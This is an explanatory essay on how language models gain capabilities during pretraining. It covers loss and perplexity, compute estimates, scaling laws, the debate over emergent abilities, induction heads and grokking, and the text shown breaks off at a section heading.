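# How neural networks acquire capabilities during pretraining, and the case for and against overseeing AI at the training stage

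## How training turns random weights into a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next, and by picking one fragment after another it can write an answer, an essay or a piece of software. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama are built on such models. The model computes its predictions from billions of numbers, called weights, that start out random. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for prediction by adjusting the weights until the predictions get better. The first and usually longest stage, pretraining, runs this procedure on trillions of words from web pages, books, papers and code.

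A model picks up nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, before developers train it to hold a conversation and long before customers use it. Some researchers and lawmakers conclude that oversight should begin during training, while others think this is the wrong place to intervene. Much of the argument concerns how much computation a training run has used and how well the model predicts text, both of which a developer can measure during the run.

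### Tokens, weights and attention heads

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces, and every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

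The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training will adjust. The final layer produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on how it built the Llama 3 family, has 405 billion weights. Before training, the weights are set at random, so the output is noise.

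Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, whose distinctive part is the attention head. At each position in the text, a head calculates how much weight to give each token so far, then mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions. A large model has thousands of heads, and nobody specifies what each one does. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes an example from a public model with 14 million weights. In a sentence like "She liked the marinated lamb", two of the four heads in one layer came to link "lamb" back to "marinated", the word that shows which sense of "lamb" is meant. The links strengthened at the same point in training that the model began to tell the two senses apart. When Trott and a colleague disabled the heads, the model got worse at this but did not lose the ability entirely.

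### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining needs no human to mark the answers, because the text supplies them. If a document reads "I like my coffee with cream and sugar", the right continuation of the first seven words is "sugar". All that remains is to score the guess. Take the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that really came next, and compute $-\ln p$. This number is the model's "surprise" at that token. It is 0 if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the token a one-in-two chance, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Pretraining loss is the average over a text of $T$ tokens:

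$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and they normally report it for text held out of the training data. Perplexity is $e^L$, which can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is, in effect, choosing among.

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of roughly 1/50,000, so its loss is about $\ln(50{,}000) \approx 10.8$ and its perplexity is about 50,000. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) put the log-perplexity of GPT-4 at about 0.91, which is a perplexity of $e^{0.91} \approx 2.5$. Training had reduced the number of tokens the model was effectively choosing between from tens of thousands to two or three.

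OpenAI measured that 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed dataset drawn from its own codebase, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figure is not a general property of GPT-4, because a model's loss can vary widely with the text. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, ran one 14-billion-weight model over English news from 2026 and over James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. The average surprise per byte of text was about three times as high for Joyce.

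The tokenizer matters too. Suppose two models give a page exactly the same total probability, but one tokenizer cuts the page into 500 tokens and the other into 1,000. The second model will then show half the loss per token, without being any better at prediction. (Greene's figures avoid this problem because they count surprise per byte.)

Greene also explains why people in the field often describe pretraining as compression. A token's surprise, computed with base-2 logarithms, is the number of bits needed to store it, provided the same model is used to decode it. The standard compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte for the news text, and a language model with 600 million weights needed 0.80. This comparison leaves out the weights, which are hundreds of times larger than the file, but it shows that lowering the loss and finding regularities in text are the same task.

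### One step of training

Training is a loop, and each pass through it changes every weight slightly. The procedure draws a batch of text, has the network predict each next token, and computes the loss. Next comes backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, which works backwards through the layers and finds the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Then each weight $w$ moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

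$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. (In practice developers use refinements such as the Adam optimizer, which also takes account of each weight's recent gradients.)

At the output, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. For any other token's score, the gradient is that token's probability. So if the correct token is "sugar" and the model gave it a 1% chance, the gradient for its score has size 0.99. The update pushes that score up and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. If the model had given "sugar" 99%, hardly anything would change, so the large corrections come from text that the model predicts badly.

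Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the scale of a real run in unusual detail because the institute published the data, code and training logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller of the two models, with 7 billion weights, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which took well over a million steps. The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and then fell gradually to a tenth of that. The training loop has no separate objective for grammar, arithmetic or chemistry. A model that learns any of these does so because it helps to predict the next token.

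### Checkpoints and the stages of training

During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, usually so that the run can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is also a working model from that point in training, and researchers can test it like any other model. Trott's observations about "lamb" came from comparing checkpoints. Anyone can do the same with Olmo 3, because its developers released all the intermediate checkpoints. Most companies publish only the final weights or none at all.

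Pretraining proper used nearly all of Olmo 3's training tokens. Mid-training followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected material rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and then a short stretch on long documents. Mid-training uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, and developers often lower the learning rate during this stage. It can affect a model's abilities more than its small share of the tokens suggests. When Meta mixed practice questions from two mathematics tests into the last part of training, its 8-billion-weight model's scores rose by 24% on the easier test and 6.4% on the harder one. The 405-billion-weight model gained almost nothing, apparently because it did not need the extra training.

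These stages produce the base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring ones. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and the first round of post-training took about nine days.

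Accounts differ on what post-training contributes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. The gains can be large. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the version with the most reinforcement learning scored 96.2%. Part of the difference comes from the second model writing out long reasoning before it answers, so the scores do not show how much of the skill was new.

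The borders between the stages are conventions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that "mid-training" has no standard definition and proposes one. Meta treats the equivalent phase as part of pretraining.

### Counting the computation

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A simple rule gives a good estimate. To process one token, the network uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per weight. Backpropagation costs about twice as much again, or 4 more. With $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, the total is

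$$C \approx 6ND$$

Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Meta trained the 405-billion-weight model on 15.6 trillion tokens. For that model, the rule gives $3.79 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and Meta reports $3.8 \times 10^{25}$.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any one token, $N$ should count only the active weights, as *UberWeb* (2026) does in its estimates for a range of open models. The formula covers a single run, so it leaves out failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Even so, anyone who knows the formula's two inputs can estimate a planned run's compute before it starts, which is a large part of the attraction for lawmakers who want a legal threshold.

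### Scaling laws

What does a developer get for more compute? Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the loss followed a power law. When data and training time were not the bottleneck, it depended on the number of weights as

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076$$

where $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. Similar laws held for the amount of data and for compute, and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. The returns are steady but poor. With the exponent of 0.050 that they found for compute, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute.

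The same work suggested how to spend a growing budget: with ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers duly built very large models on fairly little data. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

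$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of weights, and the third is for a finite amount of training. They estimated that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for all their runs, which understated how well a model can do when it trains on less text and helped lead them to conclude that model size should grow faster than data.

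Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model. Gopher had 280 billion weights and had seen 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Compute measures what went into a model, and two models with the same compute can differ a good deal in ability.

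Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, for example, was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight.

These laws are fitted to data, and why they hold is still an open research question. The floor $E$ is especially hard to estimate. According to *Skaling* (2026), the measurements constrain it only weakly, and the other constants shift to compensate for errors in it. Still, the laws have forecast the loss of the next, larger model well enough for companies to plan expensive runs around them.

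Forecasting what that model will be able to do is much harder. When developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had to work around the fact that small models often score no better than chance on mathematics and code, even though their loss is already falling predictably. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, a skill can improve greatly while the loss barely changes. Suppose that a skill affects one token in every 10,000, and that the model goes from giving the right token a 1% chance to giving it 90%. For anyone who needs that skill, the model has gone from useless to reliable, but the average loss has dropped by only 0.00045, too little to notice on the curve.

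## What "emergence" means, and when a jump lies in the measurement

Researchers use the word "emergent" for three different things, and mixing them up has caused much of the disagreement about emergence. *Emergence with scale* means that small models lack a skill and large models have it. *Abrupt learning* means that one model acquires a skill within a short stretch of its training run. Some people also call a skill emergent simply because nobody predicted it.

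The scale-based meaning of "emergence" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defined an emergent ability as one "not present in smaller models" but present in larger ones. Wei and colleagues plotted published test scores against training compute and looked for scores that stayed at the level of guessing and then rose sharply. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at several sizes and then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA improved sharply on the same test at 68 billion.

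Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, since their flat scores don't show that a rise is coming. One of their examples was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was responsible, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which kept the ordinary design, later beat chance at 540 billion weights.

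A capability can be emergent in one of the three senses but not in the others. MMLU, the exam-style test from the Chinchilla comparison, showed emergence with scale in 2022: models of about 10 billion weights or fewer scored at about chance, and models of 70 billion or more did much better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) followed individual models through training and found that their MMLU scores climbed gradually once they rose above chance. The climb began at about the same loss in each model, so a developer who had seen it in one run could have expected it in the next.

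Abrupt learning can be observed in a single model, without comparing models of different sizes. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer to add numbers of up to four digits. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped steeply. The model was expected to learn addition because that was its only task.

An ability could also grow slowly in every model, large or small, without any jump, and still surprise the first person to test for it. Wei (2023), in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that nobody has tested models on every possible task, so nobody knows everything they can do.

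### Scoring without partial credit

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, each token is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token is right, so the model earns the point with probability $p^{10}$.

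| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.80 to 0.95 per token looks like steady progress if one counts wrong tokens, and like a breakthrough if one counts perfect answers. The same point follows from the loss. If $L$ is the average loss per token of the answer and $K$ is the answer's length, then

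$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{K} = e^{-KL}$$

Even when $L$ falls along a smooth power law, accuracy stays near zero until $L$ falls to about $1/K$. Longer answers therefore seem to "emerge" later and more sharply.

Short tests make the effect worse. A model with $p = 0.5$ gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so on a 100-question test it will score zero about nine times out of ten and look on a graph like a model with no ability.

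Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped with size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly instead. When they kept exact match but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The smaller models therefore had a slight ability to add, which earlier tests had too few questions to detect.

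They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many research groups. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option highest. (Rules used on more tasks will tend to produce more jumps, so the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two.) Finally, they produced jumps on purpose, using small image networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size. They counted an image as "reconstructed" only if the error fell below a cutoff, and with the right cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

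Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, and they do not deny that models can have emergent abilities. They claim that some of the reported cases were products of the analysis. Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this in 2022, reporting that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answer improved even in models whose scores were still close to random.

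### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei replied that for many tasks exact match is the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. A smoother score would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. As counterexamples, Wei cited a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself had a large kink, and some other BIG-Bench tasks, where scores with partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as the strict ones.

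*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, makes a related point using the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The steady growth in height explains the sharp rise in success, but the athlete still has to clear the hurdle. Many real tasks, especially those with long chains of reasoning, require every step to go right, and researchers may not know how to split such a task into measurable steps until a model has solved it.

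Small models fail at some problems no matter how their answers are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. This is emergence with scale in the strictest sense, but it is also predictable, because anyone who knows the problem's difficulty can work out how many layers it needs.

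Abrupt learning can also show up in a continuous measure. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. They gave each model a string of numbers followed by part of the same string and tracked the probability of the correct next number. In one model with 410 million weights, this probability stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between neighboring checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. They traced the jump to changes in a few attention heads. A probability can grow a hundredfold and still be near zero, so slow gains may have come first, but the final rise was fast. The models all had fewer than a billion weights and the tasks were simple, so the result may not apply to harder skills in larger models.

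### A threshold in loss

Model size may also be the wrong thing to plot skills against. As Chinchilla showed, a smaller model trained on more data can beat a larger one. Wei and colleagues themselves listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model (62 billion weights) did better than chance, while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not.

Du and colleagues proposed using pretraining loss instead. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mix of English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on roughly the same curve, which was not the case on most tasks when they plotted scores against compute.

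On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. A model with 1.5 billion weights began to improve at about the same loss as one with 32 billion. None of the 28 smaller runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens, showed a clear rise on these four tests, although some had the same number of weights as models that did improve when trained on 3 trillion tokens.

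The delay on MMLU and C-Eval remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. They also questioned one of the smooth scores that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that has learned nothing about the subject averages 1.5 if it always puts all its confidence in option A, but 0.75 if it spreads its confidence evenly. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues counted only improvement beyond 0.75 as skill, and by that standard performance on MMLU and C-Eval again showed a threshold.

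This is good evidence against the idea that scoring explains every delayed start. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, since the scores climbed gradually once they began to rise. The continuous measures also covered only the multiple-choice tests. Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems by exact match, so the delay there could still come from the scoring.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. Other researchers have seen the same pattern in a different setting. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of several sizes learned to recall and continue earlier sequences at nearly the same loss, though the smallest learned one of the skills at a slightly higher loss.

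### One size, two outcomes

These comparisons usually rest on one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers on addition at each of many small sizes, changing only the random seed. The training program uses this number to generate the initial weights and the order of the data. The training problems had up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40.

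Most models either solved most of the longer problems or failed at nearly all of them. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Someone who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen a sudden jump and attributed it to the models' size.

Suppose that 30% of training runs produce a skill at one model size and 70% do at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the skill "emerge" in the larger model, a 42% chance of seeing no difference, and a 9% chance of seeing the skill only in the smaller model.

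Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure that gives partial credit, and the split into two groups remained. They also found a real minimum size. Models with one layer never managed the longer additions, even though they were perfect at the lengths they had trained on, and the first successes came at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum.

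The evidence from real language models is less direct, because pretraining a large model 80 times is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead reset the final attention layer and output layer of two Qwen2.5 models to random values 80 times, each time continuing training on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. The versions with 500 million weights split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The versions with 1.5 billion weights all scored around 25% or above. A model that scores near zero on a four-option test is not giving valid answers, so much of the split was about answer format rather than subject knowledge.

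These results don't fit well with the idea that loss determines skill. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion essay by Baherwani's group, points out that Pythia models of the same size ended with similar losses, yet only some had learned the copying task. Some of the conflict may come from what each group measured. Du and colleagues averaged over thousands of questions, while Baherwani and colleagues mostly looked at single prompts, where the effects of luck are easier to see. Loss could determine how likely a model is to have a particular skill, but not whether it has that skill in a given run.

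### Multi-digit addition

Addition is a common test case in this debate, and whether the skill counts as emergent depends on the definition. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that the largest GPT-3 model got 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit additions right, with a large jump in arithmetic between the models of 13 billion and 175 billion weights. This is emergence with scale if answers are scored by exact match, but scoring by edit distance shows steady improvement and that the smaller models already had some of the skill.

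The model size at which addition appears also varies. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 became able to do four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion weights, given a few examples in the prompt. They report eight-digit addition at 40 million weights in LaMDA models trained to write out the intermediate steps.

During training, a model learns addition as several smaller skills. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) shows a separate loss curve for each digit of the answer. The model improves at adding two digits before it improves at carrying, and chains of carries, as in 445 + 555 = 1000, remain unreliable for longer. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models learned the leftmost digit first and worked towards the units, the reverse of the order taught in school. The model that Gopalani and Hu trained also got the leading digit right before the rest.

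Exact-match scoring exaggerates these steps. A model that knows the first four digits of every five-digit answer and guesses the last gets 82% of the digits right but only 10% of the answers. When it abruptly learns the last digit, its exact-match score goes from 10% to 100%. The abrupt learning is real, but the score makes it look as if the model learned all of addition at once, when it learned only how to get the last digit.

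Even with addition, there is no clear point at which a model has acquired the ability. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, fell well below 100% accuracy as numbers got longer when they worked without running code. Misaligned digits and mistakes in carrying accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 87.9% of Claude's. Errors that share causes like these are not independent, so the formula $p^K$ only roughly predicts how often a real model gets a long sum right.

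### Anticipating a dangerous skill

These positions lead to different advice for anticipating a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks. If Wei and colleagues are right, a reassuring test result from a small model is weak evidence about a larger one, so every new model needs its own tests. They applied this to risks as well as abilities, giving unintended deception and producing harmful content as examples of risks.

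The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues seems more comforting. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI suggested that it could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable capabilities. It does offer testers a way to get early warning, by measuring partial progress and using enough questions to detect rare successes. But they must first think of the dangerous task and find a way to break it into steps.

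Smooth improvement in a model's skill can sharply increase the danger it poses. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts, and one that reaches 97% per step succeeds in 54%. The network's owner faces that higher risk even though the underlying skill grew smoothly.

Du and colleagues' results suggest watching the loss. Once a developer knows the loss at which a skill appeared in one model, they can test later models trained on the same data more often as they approach that loss. This does not help with a skill that no model has yet shown. Losses also can't be compared directly across models with different data or tokenizers, unless the developer measures every model on the same fixed text and corrects for the tokenizer.

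The work on random seeds makes it harder to infer one model's capabilities from those of another model of the same size. If 20% of runs at some size learn a dangerous skill, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five runs will learn it. A developer who retrains a model with a new seed therefore cannot rely on the old model's test results, even if the size, data and final loss are the same.

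## What changes inside a network when it learns a skill suddenly

A test score can show that a model acquired a skill between two checkpoints, but not how its computation changed. For a few simple skills, researchers have examined the networks closely enough to find out. In some cases, a few attention heads began to connect the right tokens. In one case, a general method had been forming for thousands of training steps before it affected the test score.

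### Induction heads

The best-studied example is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice in a story, the word after the next "Mrs" is probably "Dursley", and a model can predict this even if the name was not in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this together.

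Take the string K 4 Q 9 K 4 Q, which should continue with 9. At every position, the first head attends to the token just before and copies its identity into the current position. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | 4 | Q | 9 | K | 4 | Q |
| Previous token, copied by the first head | none | K | 4 | Q | 9 | K | 4 |

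The second head, called the induction head, is in a later layer. At position 7 the current token is Q, so this head attends to an earlier position whose previous token was also Q, which is position 4. It copies the token there, 9, raising the probability of 9 as the next token.

The method works on random strings the model has never seen, so it is a small algorithm, not a memorized table of word pairs. It needs both heads because a head compares the current position with earlier ones, and position 4 has no information about the Q before it until a head in an earlier layer copies it there. Ordinary one-layer models therefore never form induction heads.

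Olsson's team at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, which shows how much earlier text improves a model's predictions. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period. The training loss also had a small bump then, which is unusual for a single skill.

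The models' mistakes changed too. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, a model that had passed through this window was better at predicting the repeated name "The Dursleys". It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two changes can happen together without one causing the other. When Olsson and colleagues switched off the induction heads in small models, most of the benefit of having more text disappeared. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that this shows only that a given checkpoint depends on those heads, not that the ability developed because the heads formed.

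To test that, Olsson's team changed the architecture so that each head could match against the previous token directly, which made the first head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

The evidence is weaker for large models. The team did not switch off heads in its full-scale models and had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each. In the 13-billion-weight model, they found heads that copied random strings and also attended to the matching word in the other language when given translated text. They suggest that induction heads may account for most learning from context in large models, but describe the evidence as correlational.

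One likely reason such an ability arrives suddenly is that each half of the mechanism is useless without the other. Suppose the two halves have strengths $a$ and $b$, and the benefit to the model is $ab$. The gradient that strengthens $a$ is then proportional to $b$, and vice versa, so both grow slowly while both are weak. If they start at 0.001 and grow at these rates until they reach 1, then two-thirds of the way through the training time each has reached 0.1, and the benefit is only 1% of its final value.

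Real networks have far more parts that change during training, but perhaps only a few matter here. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a simplified transformer and finds that three of them account for the induction head and the drop in loss. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the text's length. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when the heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of words recur in the training text and how reliably the second word follows the first.

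### Grokking

Induction heads improve a model's predictions as soon as they work. A network can also keep changing long after its training loss has stopped improving, with no visible improvement in performance until much later.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. One network trained on half of the division problems modulo 97, and the other half served as a test. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all the training problems right. It improved very little on the unseen problems before step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to master them. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump "grokking". It differs from the abrupt learning of induction heads, where the training loss itself drops.

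In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network was doing during such a delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. It quickly memorized these, but its accuracy on the remaining problems rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. They reverse-engineered the finished network.

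It had learned to add by rotation. Picture a dial with 113 marks. A number $a$ corresponds to a turn of $a/113$ of the full circle, and turning the dial by $a$ and then by $b$ brings it to the mark for $a+b$. For 100 + 50, the dial goes around once and stops at 37, which is the right answer modulo 113. The network carried this out with sines and cosines. It turned each number into $\sin(w_k a)$ and $\cos(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and combined them using the standard identities for the sum of two angles. It then gave each possible answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of the terms

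$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, since the best wrong answer gets a cosine of 0.998 and the right one gets 1. The network used five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, and only the right answer scores highest at all five.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They computed two versions of the loss. The "restricted" loss keeps only the parts of the output that belong to the five dials, so it is low if the rotation method works. The "excluded" loss removes those parts and covers only the training problems, so it is low if memorization alone is enough.

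For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized. Its excluded loss fell along with its training loss, while the restricted loss stayed high. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but the rotation method was forming. The restricted loss began to fall, and the excluded loss rose because the network increasingly used rotation even for problems it had memorized. From then until about pass 14,000, the network lost the memorized answers. Accuracy on the unseen problems jumped during this last stage, after the general method had formed.

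The cleanup came from weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rotation method solves the problems with smaller weights than memorization needs, so once it worked, the shrinking pressure favored it. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok, and without it or some other form of regularization they did not grok at all. Regularization here means any pressure toward simpler solutions. (Power's team used no weight decay in their million-step run, so grokking does not always require it.)

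The restricted loss tracks the network's progress much better than test accuracy does, but Nanda's team could define it only after studying the finished network. Even then, they could not predict when the jump would come.

It is also unclear how far grokking applies to language models. Nanda's networks were trained on the same few thousand problems thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. When the arithmetic networks had enough training problems, the delay disappeared, and the losses on training problems and unseen problems fell together.

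Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for a similar delay in grammar. They trained language models with 35 to 130 million weights and tested whether each model preferred sentences like "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches". They split the test sentences by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text. On five grammatical patterns, models with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps earlier than on the unfamiliar ones. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout.

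This delay is far shorter than the one in modular arithmetic. The "unfamiliar" phrases were also not entirely new, since the models could have seen the same grammatical rule in other phrases. Muckatira and colleagues began with 67 sets of test sentences and kept the six where they could measure a delay if there was one. Five of those showed a delay.

At a larger scale, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. After the loss on a group of training texts had leveled off, the model kept changing which blocks of weights, or "experts", it used for those texts, and its selections became more similar across texts. Scores on related benchmark questions rose during this period. However, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, and Muckatira's team objects that this makes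 it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delayed rise in scores.

### Transplanting attention patterns

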